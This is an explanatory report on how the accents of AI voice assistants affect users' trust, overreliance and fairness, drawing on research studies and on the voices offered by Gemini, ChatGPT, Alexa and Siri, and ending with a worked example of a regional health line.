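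The three roles also carry different risks of overreliance. The group that waited for Phoenix's approval rejected it most firmly, even though people who wait for an agent's approval seem most likely to accept bad advice. They could catch its mistake because it concerned a ranking they had made themselves. The woman in Leeds would have no such check if she treated her assistant as an authority on ibuprofen. Ravi and colleagues don't report whether the groups' final rankings were any good, so we can't tell from the films which group relied on Phoenix most wisely.

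### How much of this was the accent

A different researcher ran the sessions for each accent, so the effect of the British voice can't be separated from that of the researcher who ran its groups. If that researcher introduced Phoenix more drily, the teachers may have drawn machines for that reason. The accidental loss of sound provides a partial check, because the same researcher ran the silent groups and those with the African American voice. Most of the teachers in the silent groups drew machines, while most of those who heard the voice drew people. That researcher's manner therefore can't by itself explain the drawings of people, but there is no similar check for the British voice.

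Each accent also had only one voice, and the voices differed in gender. The British voice (Bella) and the African American voice (Lola) were built to sound female, and the Indian voice (Arjun) was built to sound male. Ravi and colleagues adjusted the pitch to make all three sound gender-neutral, but ten of the 11 teachers who heard Arjun still thought Phoenix was male, and six of the ten who heard Bella thought Phoenix was female. Bella needed the largest pitch adjustment, which may have made it sound more artificial than the other two voices.

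The number of drawings overstates how much evidence there is. Chance would rarely produce such a difference between the British voice and the other two if all 27 teachers who heard a voice had formed their impressions independently. But the teachers had just spent about 45 minutes talking to Phoenix and to one another, and a joke about robots could have influenced a whole group, so the comparison is effectively between three groups and six.

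The films are weaker evidence still, because they show only one group per accent, and the groups were chosen partly for the quality of the recording. Phoenix also behaved differently in each group despite having the same instructions, because its replies depended on what people said. It persistently confused one group's ranking, and Ravi and colleagues describe no comparable failure in the other two. Any group might have lost patience with an agent that kept making the same mistake, whatever its accent.

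Still, people doing the same tasks with the same underlying system can picture it as a person or a machine without rating it detectably differently. A questionnaire alone would have missed this. Accent is a plausible cause. Ravi and colleagues suggest that British accents sound mechanical to Americans because so many assistants and fictional computers have them. Kirk gives the reverse explanation for why Dundonian sounds human to Scots. But the most familiar assistants in the United States have American accents, and no group heard an American voice. If Ravi and colleagues are right, a Phoenix with an American accent should also lead teachers to draw machines.

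The idea that mistakes matter less when people expect little resembles the congruency effect in Torre and colleagues' investment games. But players in those games seemed to punish a mean agent more when it had the prestigious southern English accent, whereas Ravi and colleagues think the British accent protected Phoenix. Both results fit the theory if the players expected a lot from the southern English voice and the teachers expected little from Phoenix's British one. To test this explanation, researchers would need to let people hear the agent's first sentence and then ask what they expect of the agent, before it has done anything well or badly. They could also have every researcher run sessions with every accent and have Phoenix make the same mistake at the same point in every group.

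### Stock voices and the accents people heard in them

The teachers in Ravi and colleagues' study didn't always recognize the accent the researchers had chosen. Eight of the 11 who heard the Indian voice described an Indian or South Asian speaker, but one pictured a Jamaican man. Of the six who heard Phoenix, the African American voice, only two described it as Black and one as biracial. *It's not a representation of me* reports a larger test of this problem, in which listeners judged stock voices meant to match their own accents.

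Michel and colleagues recruited people online with African, American, Australian, British or Indian accents, the five English accents that both Speechify and ElevenLabs offered in 2024. Each listener heard stock voices from both services reading passages written for young children. The companies had labelled all these voices as having the listener's own accent, but the researchers didn't tell this to the 250 people whose answers they analysed. Listeners then chose which of the five accents they thought each voice had. The table shows how often their choices matched the company's label.

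| Accent on the label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners guessing at random would have identified the intended accent 20% of the time. ElevenLabs' Indian, African and Australian voices scored below that because most listeners took them for American or British. This can invalidate experiments that use such voices. If a researcher played ElevenLabs' "Australian" voice to Australians and found no similarity-attraction, the result would not be evidence against the effect, because most of the listeners would not have heard the voice as Australian.

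The crude labels may account for some of the disagreement. "African" covers a continent, and ElevenLabs' only African voices were Nigerian, so a Kenyan listener might reasonably have rejected them. But that can't explain why no Australian recognised the Australian voices. The results are also two years old, and listeners in Liu and colleagues' study have since heard clear social differences between Yorkshire and southern English voices made with ElevenLabs' tools.

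The quality ratings did not reveal the problem. Listeners rated each voice from 1 to 5 on nine features, such as how natural it sounded and how easy it was to follow. After allowing for service and pitch, the other four accents scored between 0.07 and 0.16 points higher than the American one, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so none of the differences was significant. ElevenLabs' voices scored 0.29 points higher than Speechify's, but no accent from either service reached 4.3, the level that the industry calls excellent. Many of the high scores for "Indian" or "African" voices came from listeners who thought they were hearing an American or a Briton. A company looking only at the scores would miss this and conclude that it served all five groups equally well, and that ElevenLabs served them better than Speechify.

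ElevenLabs did better when it had a real speaker to copy. In a second survey, another 250 people listened to recordings of speakers with their own accent and compared them with clones of those speakers. On average, they rated ElevenLabs' clones 78.5% accurate in copying the accent and Speechify's 69%, with fairly similar scores for all five accents. Neither the clones nor the originals consistently sounded more natural. So ElevenLabs' stock voices probably lacked recognisable accents more because of the selection it offered than because of limits in its software. However, participants were rating how well one recording matched the other's style of speech, so a clone could have scored well by copying the speaker's pace and melody while losing some of the accent.

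### Absence and mockery

Between August and October 2024, Michel and colleagues also interviewed 26 people with the same five accents. They asked about the AI voices the interviewees already knew, then played them clones of their own voices.

Seven of the 26 interviewees had never heard an AI voice with their accent. Two of the seven were British, although interviewees also said that British accents dominate voice technology. One had a northern English accent and the other came from a coal-mining family. The voice labelled "British" on a menu usually has a standard southern English accent, which may represent someone from the north of England little better than an American accent does.

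Some people took the missing accents as evidence of whom the companies had in mind. An African interviewee concluded that the voices were "not meant for us" and thought this would change only if researchers worked on voices for African communities. Another interviewee said that most people in their country, including themselves, struggled to understand AI accents, and another would have found a Nigerian voice easier. These users find the standard accent harder to understand, so the fluency explanation would predict that they believe an American voice less. Researchers, however, often treat the standard accent as the easy one and measure the extra effort that other accents require.

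Users may reject a voice that is meant to share their accent. One Indian interviewee tried an assistant's only Indian voice and recognised the accent at once, but said that it was "not a representation of me". Sometimes it felt as if "somebody's mocking you", so the interviewee went back to the default voice. This user had rejected one particular imitation and might have kept a better one, though the company would presumably record the switch as a preference for the default accent.

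People heard similar faults in the clones of their own voices. Eight said that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five, including two Australians, said it had given them the wrong accent. ElevenLabs made fewer such errors, but six people thought it had exaggerated their accent. Survey listeners, who heard strangers' voices, had rated both services' accents as reasonably accurate. People seem to judge their own speech more strictly, and someone who speaks a dialect every day may be just as strict with an assistant that tries to speak it.

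Michel and colleagues report only one interviewee, who was British, saying outright that a local accent would increase their trust in AI. Another said that hearing a familiar voice gives "a sense of belonging". This is weak evidence that users want local voices because they would trust them more. The researchers also found interviewees partly through their own networks, and think the group was more international and culturally aware than most speakers.

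Several interviewees knew from experience how listeners judge their accents. The northern English interviewee said that people in Britain took the accent as a sign of low intelligence, while Americans took it as a sign of high intelligence. If that is right, an assistant with a northern English voice could have more authority with American users than with British ones.

Interviewees also described being misheard, which may affect their trust before an assistant gives any advice. One Indian speaker asked for a timer and got a web search until they put on an American accent. Another interviewee, from Nigeria, gave up on voice assistants after repeated failures. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), on bias in speech recognition, describes a survey that offered people in Atlanta answers such as "Voice technologies force me to change the way I talk to be understood". The survey also asked people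 who ticked certain answers, such as feeling self-conscious, to tell the story behind them. Stories like these help explain why a local voice could disappoint. An assistant that speaks with a Nigerian accent but can't understand one may seem more insulting than an American-accented assistant that makes the same mistakes.

### Voices at home, in health care and over time

People often use voice assistants around other people, who may decide how the assistants are used. Qian, Fu and Zhou interviewed 12 older adults in China and six of their adult children, and watched them use voice assistants alone and with family. The older adults wanted someone to talk to, but difficulties with regional dialects made this harder, and their children had to help. An older person who relies on a daughter to repeat questions in standard Mandarin may judge the assistant's answers partly by how the daughter reacts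 to them. Experiments that test each listener alone can't show this effect.

Users can also give a voice a role its designers didn't intend. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes a chatbot that plays a member of the public so that community health workers in rural India can practise difficult conversations. Two of the 20 health workers who saw it suggested playing its voice during home visits to persuade reluctant relatives. The researchers warn that such an authoritative voice could weaken the health worker's part in the conversation. They didn't test accents, but the case shows why accent can matter to people who didn't choose the voice. A standard accent that is harmless in training might sound like an urban authority giving orders when a health worker plays it in a village home.

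*Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants* (Green, Polite and colleagues, 2025) treats accent as one part of a larger question about trust in health care. The researchers showed 26 Black Americans, mostly in their sixties and seventies, videos and storyboards of a voice assistant that would guide people through recovery after a serious illness. Participants wanted the assistant's accent and videos to represent Black people, and they wanted medical advice specific to their race. They also worried about privacy and about who would be accountable for the assistant, which a familiar accent would not address. Many were reluctant to use it unless they badly needed it. Participants were reacting to designs they hadn't used, and most were well educated and comfortably off, so other Black older adults may have different priorities.

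Nearly all these studies cover a single session or conversation. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who speak through a device because they can't rely on their own speech, includes a longer account from its first author. Weinberg grew up in Argentina and lost the ability to speak at 15. The available Spanish voices were from Mexico and Spain, and using one made Weinberg feel "like an outsider" among friends. More than ten years later, Weinberg made an Argentine voice with ElevenLabs' software, used it for a year, and gained confidence and a renewed pride in being Argentine. After the company updated its model, the voice sometimes changed accent in the middle of a sentence.

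Most of the 53 people whom Weinberg and colleagues surveyed considered their current voice functionally adequate. Interviews with six users revealed concerns that this rating did not capture, about whether a voice gave them a sense of belonging and let them recognise themselves. These people use a synthetic voice to speak, so its accent matters far more to them than an assistant's accent does to someone asking for directions. Still, an update could change the accent of an assistant that a person has relied on for years. Nobody seems to have studied whether users would then check its advice more carefully, or for how long.

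### Why wanting a local voice may not mean relying on it

People who say they would trust a local voice may not act on its advice. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of AI writing tools, Black users who discussed African American English talked less about risk than about discomfort and a mismatch of values. The researchers argue that authenticity describes these concerns better than the usual idea of trust. Whether users find a voice authentic may not predict whether they follow its advice. For example, they might still check what an authentic-sounding voice tells them about ibuprofen.

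A shared accent may help users trust an assistant. Finch and colleagues cite research in which matching professionals with clients of the same ethnicity improved rapport and trust. But a doctor who shares a patient's accent has probably also shared some of the patient's experiences, and may know things about the patient's life that another doctor would miss. Changing an assistant's accent in the settings doesn't give it any more knowledge of the user's life. Some users may feel closer to the assistant anyway, while others may resent the imitation.

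The accent people want also depends on what the voice is for. Five of Michel and colleagues' interviewees could imagine using a clone of their voice for work, such as giving a presentation, and they found Speechify's versions "aspirational" because they sounded polished and had less of the interviewees' accents. Four of the five had complained that American and British accents dominate AI voices. They may want an assistant to speak to them in an accent like their own, but prefer a more standard voice when they have to impress someone else. Asking which accent they prefer without naming a purpose would miss this difference.

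Choosing a voice may also bring out stereotypes that have little to do with how people later use it. In *No Not That Voice Again* (2025), older adults customised an assistant's human-like features, and their choices revealed assumptions about age, gender and race. People's behaviour can also differ from their preferences. In Basoah and colleagues' experiment, people clearly preferred standard English, but the dialect made only a small difference to how often they accepted suggestions.

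A local accent could still increase reliance by persuading more people to use an assistant. Suppose 300 people in a town each ask an assistant one question, and it answers 90% of the questions correctly. If they follow 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, 216 people act on good advice and 15 on bad advice. If a local voice attracts another 200 people who behave the same way, those numbers rise to 360 and 25. An experiment that gave every participant an assistant would find no effect of accent, because each user is as trusting as before. Only a study that followed the town before and after the new voice arrived could detect the change.

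## The accents on offer in voice products and the choices open to designers

*Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app* (Joshi, 2026) announced 66 new voices for Google's assistant on 16 November 2026, covering US, UK and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean. More than ten are British, according to *Google expands Gemini's voice options with 66 new regional accents* (Keverenge, 2026), which names Geordie (from Newcastle), Scouse (Liverpool), Brummie (Birmingham), Scottish, Welsh, Northern Irish, Modern Received Pronunciation and Multicultural London English. Yorkshire isn't among those eight, so a user in Leeds may have to choose another northern voice.

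Google changed the accent but left the dialect mostly unchanged. It worked with native speakers on pronunciation, pitch and rhythm, and tried not to exaggerate regional differences. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, used local slang in some of its Scottish greetings. Google's approach is consistent with the small study by Finch and colleagues, in which listeners liked an African American accent but disliked heavy dialect in the wording. It is less clear whether Gemini can keep the same accent throughout a conversation, because it has drifted between accents before and Keverenge notes that Google hasn't confirmed a fix.

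Users may also struggle to find the voice they want. Google reportedly doesn't label its voices by region, and asking Gemini which accent it is using doesn't help.

### ChatGPT, Alexa and Siri

ChatGPT has no single default voice on phones, because people pick one the first time they use the feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* lists nine general voices and describes them by temperament. Cove, for example, is "Composed and direct", and Ember is "Confident and optimistic". None of the descriptions mentions an accent. Ember's confident manner is unrelated to how likely its answers are to be right. Live, OpenAI's newest voice mode, also has added voices for particular languages, including two Brazilian voices and two Mexican ones. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will close two older modes and move their users to Live, so familiar voices may sound slightly different to some people.

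Amazon labels the voices of Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on large language models, by gender and tone. ArcaMax (2026) lists Feminine 3 as "Inviting" and Masculine 2 as "Warm", and says Feminine 1 is the new default. Its columnist found the default a bit harder to understand because it speaks faster. According to Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses*, "Feminine 2, relaxed" is an improved version of the original Alexa voice. GeekWire reports that the eight voices include regional dialects, but the labels don't show which voice has which dialect. mobiFlip's *Amazon spendiert Alexa+ eine neue Stimme* (2026) reports that Amazon released a German voice described as feminine and powerful on 4 December 2026. Germany and Austria got the same voice, although their standard accents differ.

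When Alexa+ reached Britain in March 2026, users could not choose its accent. TechRadar's *'Tough night for Chelsea, mate'* describes a demonstration in which Alexa called an Arsenal supporter "mate" and said his team had "absolutely smashed" its opponents. The reviewer found this slightly strange in Alexa's "middle-class female voice". Amazon had localised the wording but not the accent. Google did the reverse eight months later.

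Siri's menu has long been organised by national accent. Its English voices are American, Australian, British, Indian, Irish and South African, according to Software Testing Help's *How to Change Siri Voice on iPhone (Step-by-Step)*, and Apple numbers them instead of calling them male or female. In the first test version of the new Siri voices, American was the only option, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Gains Customizable Voice Expressiveness and Pace* (2026). MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) reports that by August, users with one of three recent iPhone models could customise seven American and four British voices. The new controls for pace and expressivity still work only with American and British voices, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. People who use an Indian or Irish Siri can change its speed in the accessibility settings, but they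 can't adjust its expressivity.

### How the defaults came about

Early assistants offered accents by country. In 2019 Alexa had one female voice for each language setting, and users could change the language but not the voice, according to The Verge's *How to change Alexa's language or accent*. A customer who wanted a different English accent had to choose another country's English. Amazon at one point tied those accents to the customer's region. When it removed the restriction, The Verge's *It's easier to change Alexa's accent now if you're into that* recommended the change to anyone who dreamed of "your very own British butler". The joke gives a servant a prestige accent, and many Americans may have pictured a British assistant that way.

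Later menus offered more voices but rarely mentioned accent. Google's *New in Gemini* promoted ten voices as a way to find the right tone and style. According to 9to5Google's *New Gemini Live voices rolling out, Android widget gets Neural Expressive icons*, eight of Gemini's voices still had descriptions such as "Engaged" or "Energetic" and a note on their pitch in May 2026. Only one, Capella, was described as "British Accent". Labeling one voice this way implies that the others have no accent. Google then removed the descriptions.

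Google has also presented accents as entertainment. 9to5Google reports that in November 2025 the company suggested users try a cowboy accent while thinking up desserts. A year later Google was offering regional accents as everyday voices, for which caricature is a fault.

### One standard default

A company that offers one standard voice can test it thoroughly and correct each mistake only once. Most customers know the accent from television. They don't have to tell the company where they come from or hear a poor imitation of their own speech. Many people also want a standard accent. In the British robot survey, far more respondents chose standard southern English than the accent they had grown up with.

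There is no good evidence that a standard accent makes people follow more wrong advice. Basoah and colleagues found slightly higher acceptance of standard English wording, but the suggestions in their study contained no answers. In the investment games, players gave less money to a stingy partner when it had the standard accent. A company could reasonably argue that making a standard accent the default adds no known risk of overreliance, though the evidence is too limited to rule one out.

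A standard voice is easiest to follow for people who grew up hearing it. Some people interviewed for *It's not a representation of me* struggled with the accents of existing AI voices, so the "neutral" choice is difficult for them. Such listeners may be the majority in Lagos, even though they are a minority in an American or British test panel.

The default may also create the preferences that companies use to justify it. Several of Basoah and colleagues' participants thought standard English was simply how an AI sounds. If people learn this from products and then tell researchers they prefer standard English, their answers partly reflect the same companies' earlier decisions. A standard default is unlikely to offend anyone in a single conversation, but the objection is that across millions of conversations, the voice giving the answers always belongs to the same social group.

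### A voice matched automatically to the user

An assistant could detect a user's accent from a few words and reply in the same accent. This would help people who never open the settings, including many older users, and those who find the standard voice hard to understand. If people prefer voices like their own, as similarity-attraction theory predicts, they would get one without having to ask.

Companies already have some of the technology needed to fit a voice's accent to the user. ChatGPT detects which language a user is speaking, and OpenAI tells users how to correct it when it guesses wrong. Alexa+ recognises members of a household by voice, and Amazon says it speaks more cheerfully when the user's team has won.

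An assistant that matches its accent to the user's can often choose the wrong one, even if its software detects most accents correctly. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users have a Nigerian accent, and that the software recognises 90% of them but wrongly assigns a Nigerian accent to 5% of everyone else. It would give the Nigerian voice to 45 people who have the accent and to about 48 who don't. More than half of those who heard the voice would not share its accent, and some would wonder why the assistant had suddenly started speaking like that. A person who had worked hard to sound less foreign might take it as an insult.

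Matching a voice's accent to the user's can offend even when the match is correct, because the user may suspect mockery. The Germans in Obremski and colleagues' study gave low ratings to a robot with a synthetic German accent. People also change how they speak with the situation, so the accent someone uses with a bank may not be the one they want to hear at home.

Matching an assistant's accent to the user's probably brings little benefit, since shared accents raised ratings only modestly in most of the experiments and no experiment has shown that they improve decisions. The main danger of overreliance comes from secrecy. Users who are given a Scouse voice automatically may not realise that the company chose it for them, as they would if they had picked it themselves. On the phone, they may not realise that they are talking to a machine, since Kirk's Scottish listeners leaned towards judging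 local dialect to be human. An assistant could avoid most of these problems by asking first, for example, "Would you like me to use a Scottish voice?"

### A labelled menu

A menu of voices lets users choose which one they hear. They can pick one voice for directions and another for company, or change one they find irritating. Because they know the same system produces every voice, they also have less reason to think that a different voice means a different expert.

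Labels make the menu usable, but they also remind people of each accent's reputation. People who see "Birmingham" may reject the voice before playing it, since British people rate that accent poorly by name. Google's unlabelled list avoids this, and someone may enjoy a Birmingham voice they would never have selected from a label. However, people looking for a particular accent have to play more than ten samples and identify it by ear. A simple compromise would be to let people play each voice first and show its region when they tap for details.

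The label also has to be accurate. Michel and colleagues found that listeners often failed to recognise stock voices labelled with their own accents, and a listener from Dundee can't tell from the label "Scottish" whether the voice is from Dundee or Edinburgh. Companies could check a label by asking local listeners who haven't seen it where the speaker is from.

Alexa and ChatGPT label their voices with words such as "Grounded" and "Confident", which describe the impression a voice makes, but users may take them as describing the assistant. Amazon also lets people combine any voice with a personality, such as Brief or Sweet, but none of these voice or personality settings makes answers more accurate.

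Users may soon be able to describe the voice they want instead of choosing one from a menu. Keverenge and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch*, report that Google is working on a feature that would let users type the accent, tone and speed they want. This could serve speakers of varieties that no menu includes, but it could also produce stereotypes. If a user asks for "a wise old Indian doctor" or "a tough New Yorker", the software has to generate a matching voice, and it will probably rely on the same films and broadcasts from which people learned the stereotype.

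The evidence on overreliance is weakest for products that let users choose a voice from a menu, because most experiments assign participants a voice. People who choose a voice may trust it more because they like it, or think about it more critically because they have just compared it with others.

### A prestige accent chosen for authority

A company could learn which accent its customers trust most and give that accent to its assistant. Defenders can call this good service, because people ask for help intending to use it, and an assistant that is nearly always right can't help them if they ignore it. People often do ignore it, as Berger and colleagues' datasets show. Defenders can also point out that helplines already train their staff to sound calm and sure.

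In 2023, OpenAI and casting directors drew up criteria for ChatGPT's voices that included "An approachable voice that inspires trust" (OpenAI, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen*, 2024). They also sought actors from diverse backgrounds or who spoke several languages. The casting team shortlisted 14 of more than 400 applicants, and OpenAI selected five. The criteria don't mention accent, but judges who listen for trustworthiness may favour a prestige accent without noticing, as employers do in job interviews.

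The usual reply is that the company chooses the voice before anyone knows whether an answer is right. An accent that makes people accept correct advice may also make them accept mistakes. Whether this does more good than harm depends on four things. Let p be the share of advice that is right, and let ΔH and ΔF be the increases in acceptance of right and wrong advice. Let G be the benefit of following right advice and L the harm of following wrong advice. The more trusted voice helps on balance only if

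p × ΔH × G > (1 − p) × ΔF × L

In the earlier example of voices A and B, voice A raised acceptance of right advice by 10 points and of wrong advice by 18. If accepting wrong advice does as much harm as accepting right advice does good, voice A is the better choice once the assistant is right about 64% of the time. If the harm is ten times as great, voice A is better only once the assistant is right about 95% of the time. If an accent made only wrong answers more believable, as Pycha and Zellou's results hint, no accuracy short of perfection would justify using it.

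The formula treats trust as something to adjust, and some people will object to that whatever the result. A pharmacist's white coat also makes people more willing to listen, but it normally goes with a qualification, while a machine's London accent does not. The company would be using a prejudice about human speakers to make people believe software, and each success would reinforce the idea that knowledgeable people sound like that. University of Edinburgh guidance on accent bias identifies the problem as judging people's intelligence or competence by how they sound.

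A nurse's warm tone can help a frightened patient stay on the line and describe a symptom properly, and this benefit doesn't depend on the patient checking less. Defenders of choosing a voice because users trust it can rightly say that nobody wants nurses to sound cold, even though warmth isn't proof of skill, but this doesn't justify choosing a voice to make users check less. Designers can test a choice by asking whether the company could tell users the reason for it. Few people would mind hearing that a company chose a voice because callers find it easy to follow, but most would question the voice more if they heard it was chosen because callers question it less.

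Choosing an accent to make users more likely to accept answers may not work, because the accent that sounds most competent is often not the one that sounds warmest, and it isn't clear which of the two accents people follow. A company can also raise acceptance of right answers without changing the accent, for example by having the assistant name its source. Users can check the source, which may help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

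### A plainly artificial voice

An assistant could sound like a machine instead of imitating a human accent. No community would find its accent mocked or left out, and users would be constantly reminded that they were not talking to a person, whereas a spoken disclosure at the start of a call is easy to miss or forget.

The market is moving towards voices that sound more human. Amazon promotes Alexa+ in Britain with the line "You're not talking to technology". Apple lets users make Siri sound more robotic and neutral by moving its expressivity slider to the left, according to Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice*, but the voice is still American or British. Designers can disguise an artificial voice's accent but can't remove it, because a voice that reads "bath" aloud has to use one vowel or another.

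An artificial-sounding voice would probably make people less likely to mistake the AI for a human, but it might not make them more careful. Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than human ones before learning that any were artificial, and a flat delivery can make an opinion sound like a fact. In Torre and colleagues' robot experiment, participants tended to give a generous robot slightly more money when its voice was mechanical than when it was natural. People may expect fewer mistakes from a machine than from a friendly voice.

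Distorted speech is also likely to be harder to follow on a bad phone line or for someone with hearing loss. A designer can keep the words clear and still get most of the benefit by signalling that the voice is artificial in some other way, such as with a short tone before each answer. Researchers would need to test whether listeners still noticed the tone after a week.

### Fairness to speakers and listeners

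A company can add a hundred accents and still treat their speakers unfairly, because fairness in voice products covers several separate matters.

Which accent people associate with knowledge depends on how often they hear each one, not on how many voices a menu offers. If nearly everyone keeps the default, adding a Geordie voice to the settings changes little outside the homes that choose it. Companies could publish the share of spoken answers their assistants give in each accent. They could also use regional voices in advertisements and demonstrations, where people learn what an assistant is supposed to sound like.

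Not everyone can get a good voice in their own variety of English. Gemini's seven language variants include Indian English but not Nigerian English, although Nigeria has many millions of English speakers. Where a recognisable voice does exist, it may be no worse than an American one. Among listeners who correctly identified the accent they heard, *It's not a representation of me* found no significant difference in quality between American voices and the other four accents. On a five-point scale, British voices scored 0.23 points higher than American ones and Indian voices 0.02 points lower. Low-pitched voices scored 0.31 points lower than high-pitched ones, a bigger gap than any between American and another accent. So the main difficulty for many speakers is that nobody has made a voice in their variety. Price matters too, since Apple limits its newest controls to a few recent phones.

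The last choice is which speakers are understood and judged fairly. Amazon says it built Alexa+ to understand British speech from Newcastle to the Welsh valleys, but it offered none of those regional accents for the assistant's replies. Amazon may have been right to put understanding first, because a person can put up with a southern English voice more easily than with an assistant that mishears the name of a drug.

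A voice system can understand people and still treat them unfairly. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of November 2026 in which models from Google and OpenAI scored people's speech in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script. The shared script rules out differences in vocabulary, grammar or the quality of the answers, which leaves the sound of the speech, including pace and melody as well as pronunciation.

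A test of spoken English might have a legitimate reason to score pronunciation if it aims to measure how easily certain listeners can follow the speaker. A job interview seldom has such a reason, and two people who give the same answer should get the same mark. Human interviewers show a similar bias, but they vary, so a candidate whom one employer marks down may do better with the next. If many employers used the same model, the candidate would face the same penalty at each one. Scoring a transcript instead of the recording would remove much of the problem, as long as the software transcribed every accent equally well.

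A user's accent may also affect the advice they receive. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much audio language models' answers changed with the speaker's accent. In recordings from 24 speakers, the changes were largest when people asked for advice, with an average score of 8.25, and smallest when the models reviewed job candidates, at 1.97. The models most sensitive to accent in these recordings were mostly also the most sensitive in a second collection.

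*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that one model, LFM2-Audio, gave its most helpful answers to speakers with southern British accents and its least helpful to those with Eastern European ones, a difference of 0.59 points. In another model, Qwen3-Omni, the largest difference between accents was 0.14 points. The models were about equally respectful to everyone, with 88% of comparisons ending in a tie. When an AI judge instead picked the best and worst answers from groups, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English, so the size of the bias depends partly on how researchers measure it.

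Accent seems to affect models less on questions with fixed answers. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model's accuracy in English ranged only from 78.75% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered it by 1 to 5.25 points. Accent can matter more in open-ended advice, where responses can differ in how much they explain and which warnings they include.

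It is hard for users to notice when a polite answer is incomplete. If the reader from Bangalore asks about ibuprofen and gets a courteous answer that leaves out a warning, she has no second answer to compare it with. A company that gave her an Indian-accented voice but still left out the warning would have fixed the less important problem, and the voice might make her less likely to look for the warning elsewhere.

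### A public health line chooses a voice

Suppose a health authority in West Yorkshire sets up an AI telephone line to answer questions about medicines, vaccines and when to see a doctor. Callers include lifelong Leeds residents, Punjabi-speaking grandparents, Polish builders and students from Lagos. Technology no longer limits the authority's choice of accent much. *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's newest text-to-speech model offers developers more than 2,000 voices and lets them control accent, pace and emotion.

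A standard southern English voice is a reasonable starting point for a health line because nearly all callers would find it familiar. Some callers in Leeds might hear it as someone from London telling them what to do, which could matter if the subject is vaccination. Automatically matching the caller's accent would work badly. Callers may be hoarse, in pain or on a noisy connection, which could make their accents hard to identify, and those who noticed the voice change might wonder what else the system had inferred about them. An opening menu of ten voices would be even worse for a parent with a feverish child, though the line could tell callers that they can ask for a different voice or language at any time. A robotic voice would make it obvious that the caller is talking to a machine, but it would be somewhat harder to understand. A plain opening sentence ("I'm an AI system") would tell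 callers the same thing with almost no drawback.

The remaining proposal is to find the accent that callers trust most. In an invented example, the line gives advice in 100,000 calls and is right in 95,000. With an ordinary voice, callers follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. The trusted accent raises both figures by 3.5 percentage points, the difference found in Basoah and colleagues' experiment. If the line instead keeps the ordinary voice and urges callers to check risky advice with a pharmacist, they follow 78% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice.

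| Version of the line | Callers who follow right advice | Callers who follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voice | 76,000 | 3,000 |
| Most trusted accent | 79,325 | 3,175 |
| Ordinary voice with a prompt to check | 74,100 | 2,000 |

With the trusted accent, 3,325 more callers follow good advice and 175 more follow bad advice. The accent is worth using unless the average harm from following bad advice is more than 19 times the average benefit from following good advice. The prompt stops 1,900 callers from following good advice and 1,000 from following bad advice, so it is worth using if the harm is more than 1.9 times the benefit.

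Those ratios differ by question. A caller who is given the wrong opening hours for a clinic wastes a bus fare, but one who is wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets may suffer kidney damage. The authority can't sensibly change the accent from one question to the next, but it can leave out the prompt when callers ask about opening hours and put every question about combining medicines through to a pharmacist. These measures control reliance more precisely than the voice does, so the authority doesn't need to choose an accent for how authoritative it sounds.

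Staff could then choose the clearest voice by playing several, including a mild northern one, over an ordinary phone line to callers from each community and asking them to repeat the instructions. If two voices did equally well, the local one would be a good choice because it might encourage people to ring and would associate a Yorkshire accent with knowledge. The line should also send each answer as a text message, because people who heard the icy-road forecast made worse decisions than those who read it, and a caller who forgets the dose can reread the message.

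Using a well-known local voice brings a risk of fraud. Google's model can copy a voice from a 30-second sample, and although Google requires authorisation, criminals may use software that doesn't. The authority could tell the public that its line never makes outgoing calls or asks for bank details, so that people don't have to recognise a fake by ear.

Before spending much on any of this, the authority should have people from each community ask the system the same medical questions and check whether they get the same advice. A carefully chosen Yorkshire voice does not help a caller from Lagos if the system mishears the name of her tablets.
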